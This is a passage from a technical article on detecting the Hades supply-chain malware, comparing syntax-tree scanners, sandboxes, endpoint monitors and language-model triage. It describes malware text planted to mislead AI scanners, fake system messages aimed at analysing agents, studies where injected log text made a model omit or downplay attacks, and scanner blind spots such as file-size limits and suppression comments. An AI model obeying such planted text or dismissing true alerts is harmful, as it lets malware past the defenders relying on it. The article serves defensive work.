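A rule on a syntax tree describes a structure to look for. In Semgrep, a widely used code scanner, the pattern `eval(...)` matches any call to `eval`, whatever its arguments, spacing or comments. The rules relevant to Hades look for three things: a decoded string being evaluated, a very long literal (a value written directly in the code), and a download followed by execution.

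Line 101 of `_index.js` should trigger the first kind. In Raj's outline, the argument of `eval` is a call to a function that shifts the letters of the decoded text, rather than a fixed string.

Rules for long literals usually measure strings, but the Hades payload is an array of numbers. If its numbers take up as much space on average as those in the ai-sdk-ollama package, the array has about 1.6 million elements. A rule that counts array elements would fire on it. The tree also shows that the array is inside the argument of `eval`, which distinguishes it from a harmless table of map coordinates.

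The code that downloads Bun is harder to find, because a scanner would have to undo every layer of encoding and encryption in `_index.js` and parse the result. That code calls `curl` to fetch Bun and marks the file as executable. In the related npm malware, JFrog found that the next step writes the main payload to a temporary file, runs the file with Bun and then deletes it.

The Python hooks also download and run Bun. Their code is not encrypted, but it is inside a string that they pass to `exec`, Python's counterpart to `eval`. OSV's *MAL-2026-5284* describes such a hook in another package, synago, as a single line with one-letter names for Python's modules. In the similar hook that StepSecurity decoded, `subprocess` becomes `_s`, so the text `subprocess.run` never appears. A parser can trace `_s.run` back to the import that defines `_s`, but only if the scanner first extracts the string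 and parses it as a program.

| Rule | `_index.js` as published | Decoded layers of `_index.js` | Python hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of a decoded string | Fires | Should fire | Fires only if the rule also covers fixed strings |
| Very long string | Unlikely to fire | Fires on the encrypted data | Depends on the threshold |
| Very long array of numbers | Fires | Unlikely to fire | Does not fire |
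| Download followed by execution | Does not fire | Fires | Fires once the scanner parses the string |

The comment doesn't change any of these results. They are inferred from published descriptions of the code, not from a test, and they assume that the scanner parses the files.

### JFrog's "not a comment"

Cohen of JFrog writes that the text at the top of the sample was "Not a comment, not a fake license header." Socket describes the text in `_index.js` as a block comment. The difference matters because a parser discards comments but can't parse English prose in place of code.

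The text must have been in a comment or a string, because anywhere else it would also have broken the malware. Two ordinary words side by side are a syntax error in JavaScript, and the runtime parses the whole file before it executes any of it. The `try` block around the payload couldn't have helped, because it catches only errors that occur while the program is running.

JFrog's main analysis, which Cohen recommends for details, settles whether the text is a code comment by calling it a "multi-line comment". Raj's copy also begins with `/*`, which opens a block comment. Cohen probably meant that the text was a prompt for a model rather than a programmer's ordinary note.

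It is less clear which package Cohen's sample came from. Cohen describes an npm package of type definitions, which matches one JFrog analysed in the wave before Hades. But JFrog reports such text only in four PyPI packages: dreamgen, mem8, orchestr8-platform and ray-mcp-server. Cohen's article may combine details from two samples.

### Limits that added text can cause

Text in a comment can still affect a scanner before parsing begins, because it counts towards any limit on file size even though the parser would discard it. Semgrep ignores files larger than 1,000,000 bytes by default, according to its command reference. xgrep, a scanner from the security company Mondoo, also skips source files above 1 MB, according to Mondoo's *File Filtering*.

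Adding a million bytes takes 10,000 comments of 100 characters each. The npm package that repeated "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times may have added that much, since 40,000 repetitions, each followed by a space, come to one million bytes.

As with YARA, an operator can easily mistake a skipped file for a clean one. Semgrep lists all skipped files only when the operator asks for detailed output, and by default its log shows at most 100 entries of such a list.

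Semgrep also stops applying a rule to a file after five seconds, and skips the file once three rules have timed out. Comments should do little to cause these timeouts, because they add nothing to the tree that the rules search. Even a very long string adds only one item. Minified JavaScript, however, can slow scans considerably, according to Semgrep.

By default, Semgrep doesn't report findings on a line that ends with a comment containing `nosem`. Developers use this to silence false alarms in their own code, but a malware author can use it to hide findings in a package. No published account of Hades mentions such a comment. When scanning untrusted packages, it is safer to turn the feature off with `--disable-nosem`.

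Datadog's *GuardDog*, the documentation for version 3.2.0, lists no maximum size for individual files. It does list limits for a whole package, including 2 GB of unpacked data and a compression ratio of 100 to 1, which protect the scanner from archives designed to exhaust its disk space. Repeated text can compress by more than 100 to 1, so a package made up mostly of repeated text might exceed the compression limit. A pipeline should treat the resulting error as a missing verdict.

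### Large files and parse failures

The Hades file is more than five times Semgrep's default size limit, mostly because of its encoded payload. Semgrep's optional filter for minified code would also exclude it, because the file's lines average about 53,000 bytes and the filter's threshold is 1,000.

An operator can raise the limit, but the scanner then has to build and search a tree containing about 1.6 million numbers, and some rules may time out after five seconds. Socket is therefore right that AST parsing "still works" as a technique, but Semgrep would not parse `_index.js` with its default settings.

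GuardDog no longer parses source code for its rules. It used Semgrep for this until version 3.0, which came out on 26 June 2026, less than three weeks after the Hades attacks. Datadog's *Introducing GuardDog 3.0* (2026) explains that Semgrep used a lot of memory on large files and was slow on packages with many files. The company's Semgrep rules also fitted specific examples of malware too closely. According to Datadog's release notes, version 2.6.0 had already included a fix for Semgrep timeouts and a way to set the maximum file size.

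The new version of GuardDog uses YARA rules, so it can examine a file like `_index.js` without parsing it into a tree, but it can no longer ignore comments as a parser can. It now looks for a capability, such as network access, together with a sign of a threat, such as a sensitive file name. Words in a comment could match either, which would mostly cause extra false alarms rather than missed malware. Guo and colleagues measured an 89.9% catch rate for GuardDog, but that figure may not apply to the new version. They describe the tool as following the flow of data through code, which fits its old Semgrep rules better.

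A file that the scanner can't parse may also pass unnoticed. Semgrep returns its error code for invalid syntax only if the operator sets `--strict`, and it names the files that failed to parse only in its detailed output. Text inside a comment shouldn't cause a failure, and loose text that broke the parser would normally also stop the program from running. The more serious risk is a program that runs correctly but uses newer syntax than the scanner's parser understands.

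### Code outside the source files

Some malicious code is in files that a source parser never opens. Raj and Socket report that the six bioinformatics packages started `_index.js` from compiled extensions, which contain machine code instead of source code, but public records contradict this for five of the six.

OSV's *MAL-2026-5316* (2026) identifies the trigger in gpsea as a startup hook named `gpsea-setup.pth`. OSV's records for pyphetools, embiggen and ppkt2synergy describe the same kind of hook, as does Corgea's *Malicious code in phenopacket-store-toolkit (PyPI)*. These entries share much of their wording, so they may come from a single analysis. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-236* (2026) is stronger evidence for pyphetools because it links to the `.pth` file inside the published package.

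Raj and StepSecurity disagree about whether the trigger in the sixth package, ensmallen, is in a compiled library or in `__init__.py`. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-232* (2026) reports only that the payload runs when a program imports the package, and links to `_index.js`. JFrog's analysis of the worm suggests a third possibility, a `.pth` hook, which the worm's routine for infecting PyPI packages adds to an existing wheel. If the worm did this to ensmallen, the compiled libraries may be part of the original package.

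A startup hook is a much smaller obstacle to code parsing than a compiled extension. A `.pth` file can contain ordinary Python, but a scanner that chooses its parser by file extension may not recognise it as Python. Semgrep's option for files with unknown extensions applies only to files that the operator names individually, not to those Semgrep finds in a folder. A package scanner can fix this by sending the executable lines of every `.pth` file to its Python parser.

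Compiled extensions are still a blind spot, regardless of what happened in ensmallen. Mondoo lists a PyPI package from a December 2025 campaign whose compiled extension hid code that stole Telegram files on import. Trend Micro describes a version of the InvisibleFerret malware built with Cython, a tool that turns Python into compiled code. Simple text searches for Python scripts no longer find it, but the compiled file still contains many traces an analyst can use.

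Scanners need separate tools for these files. xgrep, for instance, has dedicated readers for compiled programs of up to 256 MB, so libraries of about 57 MB like those in ensmallen would be within its limit. Socket recommends reviewing any package that contains both a compiled Python extension and `_index.js`. A scanner can check for that combination without analysing the machine code, but the check would miss an attack that used a different file name.

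Parsing has a different limit with the package langchain-core-mcp, whose payload is missing. A scanner that extracts and parses the code in the hook can detect that the package downloads Bun to run a JavaScript file from outside the package. That is enough to justify blocking the package, but the parser can't determine what the missing file would do.

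## Behavioural rules and sandboxes

The encoding in the Hades file gets in the way of every method that reads the file, but it can't hide what the program does once it runs. The program still has to download Bun, open files that contain credentials and send the contents somewhere. When Socket says that behavioural rules "still work", it could mean any of three kinds of detection:

- Set-up rules check how a package arranges for its code to run, for example through an installation script. The defender doesn't have to run anything.
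- Sandboxing runs the package on an isolated machine and records what it does.
- Endpoint monitoring records what programs do on a developer's computer or a build server, where the real credentials are.

### Why a comment has no effect

Set-up rules check the few places that control when code runs. In an npm package, the installation scripts are in `package.json`, which can't contain comments. In a Python package, a startup hook is a line beginning with `import` in a `.pth` file. The text at the top of `_index.js` is in neither place, so it can't add or remove a trigger.

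Sandboxes and endpoint monitors mostly record system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file, starts another program or connects to the internet. Many Linux monitors use eBPF, which *GoLeash* (2025) describes as a way to run small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, with very little slowdown. Bun discards comments before executing the code, so a comment can't make a system call.

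The comment leaves one small trace, a slightly higher count in any monitor that records bytes read, because Bun has to read the whole file from disk. Some statistical detectors use such counts, but the comment in the Hades file is probably too small to affect their results.

### Signals in the Hades packages

A defender could look for any of these signals without using a language model:

| Signal | Where it is visible | Main weakness |
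|---|---|---|
| Code that runs when Python starts | The package's `.pth` file | Some legitimate tools do this, including setuptools |
| Code that runs on import | A sandbox that imports the package | Most packages run some code on import |
| Download of Bun | The hook's code, or network records | The download comes from Bun's official GitHub page |
| Reads of credential files | Sandbox or endpoint records | Legitimate tools read their own credentials |
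| Bun as the upload tool | The registry's record of the upload | An attacker can change the identifier |
| No matching release on GitHub | A comparison of PyPI with the project's repository | Some projects don't publish every release on GitHub |

The upload identifier is the name that a program gives when it sends a package to PyPI. Raj found that all six bioinformatics packages had the identifier `Bun/1.3.13`, although Python developers normally upload with tools such as twine. Socket reported `Bun/1.3.14` for langchain-core-mcp, so a rule that matched only `Bun/1.3.13` would have missed it.

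Raj also recommends looking for version numbers far ahead of a project's previous release. This check would have flagged the malicious versions of ensmallen, which jumped from 0.8.47 to 0.8.101, and of embiggen. It would have missed those of pyphetools and gpsea, which had the next number in the sequence.

Two of the signals Cohen found in the related npm sample also concern how the package is set up: the out-of-place installation script and the unexplained dependency on Bun.

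Installation scripts are a strong clue to malware on npm. Guo and colleagues found them in 81.6% of the malicious packages they studied, and cite an earlier finding that only 2.2% of all npm packages have them. But if one release in 1,000 were malicious, a rule that flagged every installation script would raise about 27 false alarms for each malicious release it caught.

Combinations of signals work better than single signals. On average, the tools in that study detected 85.4% of the packages that both collected data and sent it out, compared with 40.0% of those that only collected data and 72.2% of those that only sent it. The most revealing combination in Hades is a Python package that installs a startup hook, downloads a JavaScript runtime and uses it to run a file. Socket considers this behaviour malicious even in langchain-core-mcp, where the payload is missing.

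Set-up rules cover only the triggers their writers thought of. Some earlier npm packages in the campaign ran commands through a native build file, so a rule that checked only the scripts in `package.json` would have missed them.

### What led to the quarantine

Endor Labs reported the six bioinformatics packages and PyPI quarantined them, though Endor Labs states that it quarantined them itself, within 30 minutes of publication. In its account of two earlier attacks, PyPI (2026) says it gives extra weight to reports from a group of trusted reporters, which can trigger an automatic quarantine. Raj lists two times for each package. If the later one is the time of quarantine, PyPI quarantined the packages 3 to 23 minutes after publication.

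Raj doesn't identify what raised the first alert. The article recommends rules based on the upload identifier, the version numbers and the near-simultaneous publication for catching future attacks, so analysts may have noticed these signs only during the investigation. Endor Labs' *Malicious Package Detection* describes a system that combines "agentic reasoning" with static analysis and more than 150 other signals, and the company sends unclear findings to its researchers. The quick quarantine is good evidence for this mixture of methods, but it doesn't show that behavioural rules would have caught Hades without AI.

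### Getting Hades to run in a sandbox

A sandbox records only the behaviour it triggers. In *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, 94.4% of the newly discovered malicious PyPI packages attacked during installation and 4.2% on import. Hades is unusual in not attacking during installation, because installing a wheel only copies its files. A sandbox that only installed a Hades package would therefore record no attack. The sandbox also has to start Python again to activate a startup hook, and import the package to activate an import trigger.

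*DySec* (Mehedi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) used eBPF to record the installation of 14,271 Python packages, about half of them malicious, on 16 Raspberry Pi computers. Its published procedure accepts only `.zip` and `.tar.gz` files, so it would skip the Hades wheels. If it accepted wheels, it would set off a startup hook by accident, because it checks each installation with a command that starts Python again. It would still miss code triggered by an import, because it never imports the package.

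The hardware could matter too. If Raj is right that ensmallen's trigger is in its compiled libraries, a Raspberry Pi probably couldn't run the trigger, because the libraries' names refer to Intel processors.

A sandbox without internet access can't download Bun, so the credential stealer never starts, but the attempted download is still suspicious. Similarly, a sandbox that ran langchain-core-mcp would record the startup hook and the download, but it would record the theft only if it also contained a copy of the missing payload.

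### Catch rates and costs

*eDySec* (Mehedi, Jurdak and colleagues, 2026) applied deep learning to the DySec recordings and raised accuracy from 96% to 99%. The table compares both systems with Packj's tracing mode, which runs npm packages. The DySec and eDySec rates are estimates based on the published accuracy and error figures.

| System | Registry | Malicious packages caught | Harmless packages flagged | Time per package |
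|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, tracing mode | npm | 95.5% | 63.9% | 17.9 seconds |
| DySec | PyPI | About 95% | About 3% | 120 seconds of recording |
| eDySec | PyPI | About 99% | About 1% | Same recordings, plus 0.17 seconds to classify |

In the DySec study, running the packages improved accuracy by less than a percentage point over a classifier that used only their static features, which was 95.3% accurate. The study reports in its summary that DySec reduced missed malware by 78.65% compared with static analysis, but its detailed results don't support this. The most accurate static classifier missed 42 malicious packages in the test set, and DySec's error rate implies that it missed about 51.

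Some of DySec's accuracy may also come from broken packages. About 12% of the packages didn't install normally, according to *QUT-DV25* (2025), which describes the same collection. Setup files were missing from 161 malicious packages and none of the harmless ones. A classifier could therefore recognise about 2% of the malware by its missing files rather than its behaviour.

The computing time needed to run every new PyPI package in a sandbox looks manageable, although a common objection is that sandboxes are too slow and expensive for this. *One Detector Fits All* analysed 91,949 packages in 37 days, or about 2,500 a day. At two minutes each, that many packages would take 83 hours of machine time a day, which would require four computers. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* reports 579 seconds per package for Hercule, a dynamic analysis tool, which would require 17. Testing each package on several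 operating systems would multiply these numbers. A sandbox isn't necessarily slower than a language model, since SocketAI took 146 seconds per package in the npm study.

False alarms are a bigger burden. A scanner checking 2,500 packages a day would raise about 80 false alarms at DySec's rate and about 1,600 at Packj's, far more than PyPI's maintainers have time to review.

The delay also matters because PyPI publishes a package before outside scanners have checked it. When attackers compromised LiteLLM in March 2026, the first report came after 79 minutes and the quarantine after 152. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute, and PyPI estimates that 40–50% of them fetch the latest version. Even a sandbox that caught the malware in two minutes would have allowed well over 1,000 installations of the malicious version.

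### Malware that avoids observation

Several of the attackers whose malware carries text aimed at AI scanners also use older methods to avoid being observed, such as UAC-0099's checks for analysis tools. Check Point Research found that Skynet checks whether it is running on a virtual machine, as programs in a sandbox usually are. Hades looks for security products from companies such as CrowdStrike and SentinelOne, and exits if the computer's language is set to Russian. It also keeps running in the background after the command that started it has finished, so a sandbox that stops recording too early would miss the theft.

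Gaslight can be hard to observe because its operator supplies settings when the program runs, including the details of the Telegram account that controls it. The sample on VirusTotal doesn't contain these settings, so SentinelLABS based its analysis on the file's contents. A sandbox with only that file would probably have recorded little of what the backdoor can do.

Sandbox operators can overcome some of these defences. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026) describes a system that runs a sample repeatedly and intervenes when the sample tries to avoid analysis. A language model helps write the YARA rules that control these interventions. The system revealed behaviour in known malware families that ordinary sandbox runs had missed.

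### Monitoring the machine under attack

Endpoint monitoring avoids many of these problems because the malware runs on the kind of machine it was written for, with real credentials and any settings it needs. But the alert may come too late. The attacker's GitHub account began receiving stolen data at about 03:30 UTC, 20 minutes after the bioinformatics packages appeared. One file that Raj inspected has a timestamp of 03:31 in its name, two minutes before the apparent quarantine of ensmallen.

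Credential reads are a good signal for an endpoint monitor. A cloud company's software has reason to read that company's keys, but few legitimate programs also open SSH keys, Docker settings and password managers. By the time a monitor has recorded enough of these reads to be confident, the malware already has some of the data, but stopping it then may still prevent it from uploading that data.

StepSecurity sells Harden-Runner, a monitor for build servers. In a demonstration by the company, Harden-Runner detected Hades trying to read secrets from the build process's memory and stopped it before it could finish. Raj reports that Hades disables Harden-Runner before it starts stealing credentials. Hades can do this only if it has access to Docker, which manages isolated environments on the server. The demonstration is good evidence that Harden-Runner can stop Hades, but Harden-Runner may fail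 on servers where Hades can reach Docker.

Endpoint rules can also be too narrow. Raj notes that some products watch for Python starting Node, the usual program for running JavaScript outside a browser. Hades avoids such rules by using Bun instead. A rule about Python starting any program it has just downloaded would cover both cases. Rules about network destinations are less useful because Hades downloads Bun from GitHub and sends stolen data there, and developers' computers connect to GitHub all the time.

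A late alert makes the clean-up riskier too. StepSecurity found that Hades installs a background service that checks the stolen GitHub token every minute and deletes the user's files if GitHub rejects it. Defenders should disconnect the machine or remove the service before they revoke the token.

### When a language model reads the log

Sandbox reports can be long, and some defenders use a language model to summarise them. *MaLAware* (2025) takes reports from Cuckoo, an open-source sandbox, removes details such as timestamps and hashes, and prompts a model to explain what the malware did. A comment still can't reach the model this way, but a program can print a message or put words in a file name, and the report may include both. The report is accurate, because the program did create a file with that name, but the model may treat the name as an instruction or as a message from the sandbox.

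Gaslight's 38 fake system messages use a similar deception, but SentinelLABS concludes that they target the AI agent analysing the file, not the sandbox. SentinelLABS doesn't report that Gaslight prints the messages when it runs, so they would most likely reach a model through text extracted from the file. Gaslight does remove its Telegram access token from its error messages, so logs that the malware writes itself can be misleading.

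The closest published test used network logs. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) gave GPT-4o mini artificial attack records with text added to fields that an attacker controls, such as web addresses and user names. They tested each combination of added text, task and defence on 120 malicious records.

Direct orders never led the model to classify an attack as benign. False claims of authority did so for 68% of the records with a basic prompt, and for 15% when the prompt marked the fields as untrusted. Summaries were much more vulnerable. Text that imitated the structure of the log led the model to omit the attack, play it down or accept the attacker's conclusion in 96% of them. Filtering suspicious phrases out of the log was the most effective defence against this and reduced the rate to 27%. With the basic prompt, the misleading summaries rarely contained an explicit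 "benign" label, so software that checked for one would have missed nearly all of them.

GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, and current models would probably resist more of these attempts. The difference between tasks is still a reason for caution, because analysts often want a summary from a sandbox report.

Text added to an agent skill can change what a sandbox observes, because a language model carries out the skill's instructions. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) has an AI agent run each skill in a sandbox. If text in the skill makes the agent refuse a harmful step, the sandbox never records that step. The researchers therefore keep the agent's statements separate from the records of system calls, network traffic and file changes, and don't treat a reported refusal as evidence that the behaviour occurred. Ordinary sandboxes could also keep the two separate, applying fixed rules directly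 to the recorded actions and using a model's summary only as an explanation.

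## Combining conventional detection with AI triage

A defender who runs both conventional checks and a language model needs a rule for files on which the two disagree. That rule determines how much damage text aimed at the model can do. If the model can only add alerts, the text can at most prevent the ones it would have added, but if the model can also close alerts, the text can cancel a correct detection by the conventional checks.

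### Who may overrule whom

Let C(file) be 1 if the conventional layer flags a file and 0 otherwise, and let A(file) be the same for the AI layer. A pipeline that holds a file when either layer flags it computes max(C, A). If the AI layer instead reviews conventional alerts and may close them, the pipeline holds a file only when both layers flag it, so it computes min(C, A).

When the text doesn't affect the conventional layer, C(file + text) equals C(file), and therefore:

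max(C(file), A(file + text)) ≥ C(file)

min(C(file), A(file + text)) ≤ C(file)

The first rule catches at least as much malware as the conventional layer alone, even if the text fools the model every time. Under the second, text that fools the model can lead to the release of a file that the conventional layer had correctly flagged.

The first guarantee holds only if the conventional layer is unaffected. Windows Defender was affected in the experiment by Choi and colleagues, where the minimum would have dropped by ten files.

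Holding a file when either layer flags it also produces more false alarms. In the npm study by Guo and colleagues, GuardDog flagged 2.5% of the harmless packages and the AI scanner IntelGuard flagged 1.5%. A registry that held every package flagged by either tool would hold between 2.5% and 4.0% of harmless packages, depending on how much the tools' false alarms overlap.

### Products that let a model close alerts

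Companies let a model close alerts, despite the risk, because conventional scanners raise more false alarms than people can read. Datadog's code scanner uses a model to judge whether certain findings are more likely to be true or false positives. Users can filter out the likely false positives, but the model's explanation appears next to each finding for engineers to check.

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested such filters on 433 alarms from a code analyser at Tencent, 328 of which were false. Methods that combined a model with further program analysis removed 94–98% of the false alarms and kept most of the real bugs. In *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, a model that reviewed OSSGadget's alerts also lost very few true detections. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), however, cites work in which coding agents filtered out most false positives but risked suppressing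 real vulnerabilities.

Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent sorts suspicious emails that employees report and resolves the ones it judges harmless, so analysts never read them. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested this arrangement at Microsoft with 167 professional analysts. On a set of emails that the agent had classified perfectly, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without it. About 83% of the gain came from skipping the emails it judged harmless.

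Bono also simulated an agent that missed a fifth of the malicious emails. Analysts still found five times as many malicious emails per minute, and the share they caught did not fall by a statistically significant amount. This is good evidence for letting a model close alerts under ordinary conditions, but Bono does not report testing emails with text aimed at the agent.

Some pipelines let a model close alerts without describing its role that way. Helsing's *AI-assisted vetting of software packages* describes how the defence company passes findings through two model layers. A security engineer takes over if both layers call a finding malicious, so text that misleads either layer could keep the finding from the engineer at this step. Helsing reduces this risk by tuning both layers to flag too much rather than too little, and a person makes the final decision about each package.

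A fast model that selects files for a more thorough one has similar power. Datadog uses this design in BewAIre, its system for finding malicious code changes. Virus Bulletin's *I will find you and I will flag you*, the summary of a conference talk, describes a fast model that reads the changes in every new package release and picks some for an AI agent to investigate. If only the fast model can start an investigation, an attacker can prevent one by misleading that model. Its mistakes matter less if an alert from GuardDog, which the speakers also use, can also start an investigation.

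### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented, except for two rates based on published tests. Suppose a registry receives 100,000 packages, 100 of them malicious. Its rules catch 70 of the malicious packages and flag 2% of the 99,900 harmless ones, producing 1,998 false alarms. A model then reviews all the alerts and closes 95% of the false ones, in line with the Tencent results.

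The model also closes some true alerts by mistake. Suppose it closes 5% of them normally and 35% when the malware contains text aimed at the model, the success rate Fetterman reports for the best techniques.

| What the model may do | Malware still flagged, without the text | Malware still flagged, with the text | False alarms left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close any alert | 66.5 | 45.5 | About 100 |
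| Close only alerts from weak rules | 68.5 | 59.5 | 193 |
| Close nothing | 70 | 70 | 1,998 |

The middle row assumes that a few strong rules account for 40 of the 70 catches and only 98 of the false alarms. The model can't change those alerts, so the text can affect only the other 30 catches.

Never letting the model close alerts gives the best protection. However, reviewing the 1,998 false alarms at one minute each would take a person 33 hours, and PyPI's maintainers can spare 20 minutes a week. The model could instead sort the alerts without closing any, so that people start with the most suspicious. This helps only if somebody eventually reads the whole list. If people stop after the first 200 alerts, text that pushes a true alert to the bottom has the same effect as text that gets it closed.

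### How many true alerts models close by mistake

The 5% in the example may be too low, because models in several recent tests closed a far larger share of true alerts, even without text meant to mislead them.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the computer systems of a large technology company and hid attacks among normal activity. In one two-day run, the conventional detectors found 39 of 73 attacks. Gemini 4 then reviewed the alerts and cut false alarms from 32.7 to 3.3 a day, but it also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks. A smaller Gemini model did the same for 17. If the registry in the example lost detections at Gemini 4's rate of 31%, it would keep only 48 of its 70, even if none of the malware contained text aimed at the model.

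In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1,247 alerts from a four-day attack scenario and let it search the surrounding logs. They compared five common ways of organising the model's reasoning. Even the best one dismissed 40.4% of the alerts that came from the attack. The model often closed an alert because a search found nothing, even though it may have searched in the wrong place. Asking it to review its own work made the results worse. One method corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 correct ones.

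Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it, and a third judges between them. The judge requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts, about 229, to analysts. Roughly 218 of those were real attacks.

However, a much simpler policy would have done slightly better on the same alerts. Two rules about web-server errors raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. If the defender had sent every alert from those two rules to an analyst, regardless of the model's verdict, the analyst would have received 97.8% of the attack alerts. The defender would have needed past alerts to know how reliable the two rules were, and other attacks would set off other rules.

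### Limiting what the model may close

Canale tested a policy of this kind. Alerts above a fixed risk level, and some rare, severe signals, went to analysts without the model's approval. The model could close the rest only with a stated confidence of at least 0.9. Over three simulated runs, the detectors found 127 attacks, and 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's answer. Gemini 4 dismissed none of the remaining 25, while false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new runs, it dismissed 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on its answer.

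The limit on risk is more dependable than the limit on confidence, because ordinary software calculates the risk, while the confidence score comes from the model itself. Canale also trained a small model on labelled alerts, and it ended up outputting a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, so a threshold of 0.9 had no effect.

Another approach is to have the model prepare the analysis and let a conventional tool decide. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, studied 200 warnings about Android driver code, 40 of which were confirmed bugs. When GPT-5.5 decided which warnings to drop, it dropped 27.5–45% of the confirmed bugs. The researchers then had the model write a small test program around the suspicious code, and a conventional analyser checked whether the error could occur there. They dropped a warning only if the analyser ruled the error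 out. Across four models, this removed 48.8–63.8% of the false alarms and none of the confirmed bugs.

Letting GPT-5.5 decide was 2.0 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate overall because it removed more false alarms. A defender who chose a system by overall accuracy would therefore have picked one that hid at least a quarter of the bugs.

An analyser can sometimes rule out a particular error, but no analyser can prove that a software package is harmless. A registry can still use ordinary software to check an AI model's findings about narrower facts. For example, if the model identifies an installation script as the same as the one in an earlier release that a person has approved, ordinary software can compare the two scripts and close the alert only if they match exactly.

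### Why miss rates can't simply be multiplied

Suppose that the registry's model reads every package, and that the registry holds anything flagged by either the rules or the model. The rules miss 30% of the malware and the model misses 10%. Multiplying the two rates suggests that only 3% gets past both. The correct calculation is:

P(both miss) = P(rules miss) × P(model misses, given that the rules missed)

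The last term is the model's miss rate on the malware that the rules didn't catch. Using 10% assumes that the two layers fail independently, so the model does as well on those files as on any others. If the rules also miss every file that the model misses, 10% of the malware gets past both layers instead of 3%.

Attackers can increase the overlap on purpose. GuardDog and many YARA rules are public, so an attacker can test a file against them before releasing it. If the rules don't flag the file and it also carries text that makes the model miss the malware, it evades both layers. In the worst case, all 30 malicious packages that the rules missed also get past the model, ten times as many as multiplying the two miss rates would give. The registry's rules still catch the other 70.

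Two layers can also fail for the same reason. Choi and colleagues' changes to their Windows files got malware past both Gemini and Windows Defender. The size of the Hades file could defeat both Semgrep at its default settings and many AI scanners.

People who see the model's verdict aren't an independent layer either. Bono gave analysts some malicious emails with a false "not malicious" verdict and a plausible explanation from the agent. They missed 46% of these emails, while analysts without the agent missed 17%. Bono argues from this that people shouldn't review emails the agent has judged harmless, since they would mostly agree with it. For files that may contain text aimed at the model, the result is a better reason to show analysts the evidence before the model's verdict.

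### A pipeline step by step

The following sequence combines recommendations from Cohen, Choi and colleagues, and Cloudflare with the limits on the model's authority described above. No one has published a test of the whole sequence.

1. Run the conventional checks on the original file. Record each result as "flagged", "not flagged" or "not completed". If a scanner skips the file because of its size or runs out of time, the result is "not completed".
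2. Prepare a copy for the model, with comments removed and very long values shortened. Keep the removed text for a separate check.
3. Pass this copy to the model as marked data. Cohen recommends a clearly fenced block and a statement that everything inside is under analysis and is not a request to act on.
4. Give the model verified facts, such as the result of a signature check, in a separate part of the prompt from anything that the file claims about itself.
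5. Check the model's answer with ordinary software. Accept it only if it is in the required format and the model received all the relevant code.
6. Count model-directed text as evidence against the file. Cohen and Fetterman both recommend this, but harmless files also contain notes for AI tools, so the text should lead to a closer look and not to automatic blocking.
7. Hold the file if a strong conventional rule or the model flags it. Send it to a sandbox or a person if any required result is missing or the evidence conflicts.

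The model can add suspicion at several points in this sequence, but it can't remove an alert from a strong rule. To keep the number of false alarms manageable, most defenders will need to let the model close alerts from weak rules, within limits like the ones Canale tested.

Holding a file works differently depending on who runs the pipeline. A company can delay a new package before its developers install it, whereas PyPI quarantines a package after some people have already installed it.

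### Facts and claims

Choi and colleagues argue that AI scanners are vulnerable to false stories because they treat strings inside a program as facts about it. They propose having ordinary software test each claim before the model sees it, for example by checking the program's digital signature. The model then receives the claim labelled "verified", "unverified" or "contradicted".

The software can also compare a program's file name, size and version number with those of the genuine product. For Linux programs, Choi and colleagues suggest checking where the package came from and how it was built. Scanners for npm or PyPI packages could similarly check the registry's upload record and the project's GitHub releases.

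Verifying an identity with these checks doesn't show that the file is harmless. The Hades attackers used stolen tokens to publish malicious versions of real packages, so a check of the publisher's account would have found the right account. The upload records were more useful because they contained the unusual identifier for Bun. A scanner should therefore treat a verified claim as evidence only of what was checked. For instance, confirming that an account normally publishes a package doesn't show whether the new code is safe.

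### Failing closed

A pipeline fails closed if it holds a file whenever the AI's verdict is missing, refused or malformed. Cohen calls a refusal "a null result, not a green light" and recommends sending the file to static analysis, a sandbox or a person. Malformed answers like those in Cloudflare's experiment need the same treatment, because a system that blocks a script only when it receives a properly formatted order would otherwise let the script through.

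The Hades file shows why the conventional layers need to fail closed too. Semgrep skips `_index.js` by default, and Claude's safety filter blocked a closely related file. A pipeline that used only these two tools and released any package without alerts would release this one. If it failed closed, it would hold the package even though neither tool had recognised any malware.

Failing closed would also hold back harmless files that a scanner can't read. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues counted unread files as benign in their experiment because checking them all by hand would be impractical at npm's scale. Almost none of their large files went unread once they shortened the code and, where necessary, selected the three most suspicious parts. Preparing files this way makes it much more practical to hold every file that remains unread.

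But shortening the file adds a new risk, because the scanner may leave out the part that contains the malicious code. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues found that such omissions caused some of the remaining misses. A well-designed pipeline would therefore not clear a whole file because three parts of it looked clean.

### Telling the model to distrust the file

The easiest defence is to add a warning to the model's instructions. Choi and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro that the attacker controlled the strings, section names and metadata, and that it should verify any claims in the file about itself. The warning didn't mention false stories about security products. They compared Gemini's answers with and without the warning on the 35 Windows samples that contained such a story.

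| Gemini's verdict | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 29 of 35 | 15 of 35 |
| Any verdict short of malicious | 31 of 35 | 22 of 35 |

The warning helped with 14 files and made none worse, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. But Gemini still classified 42.9% of the malware as benign even when explicitly told not to trust the embedded text. The warning is worth using because it takes almost no effort to add, but a pipeline can't depend on it.

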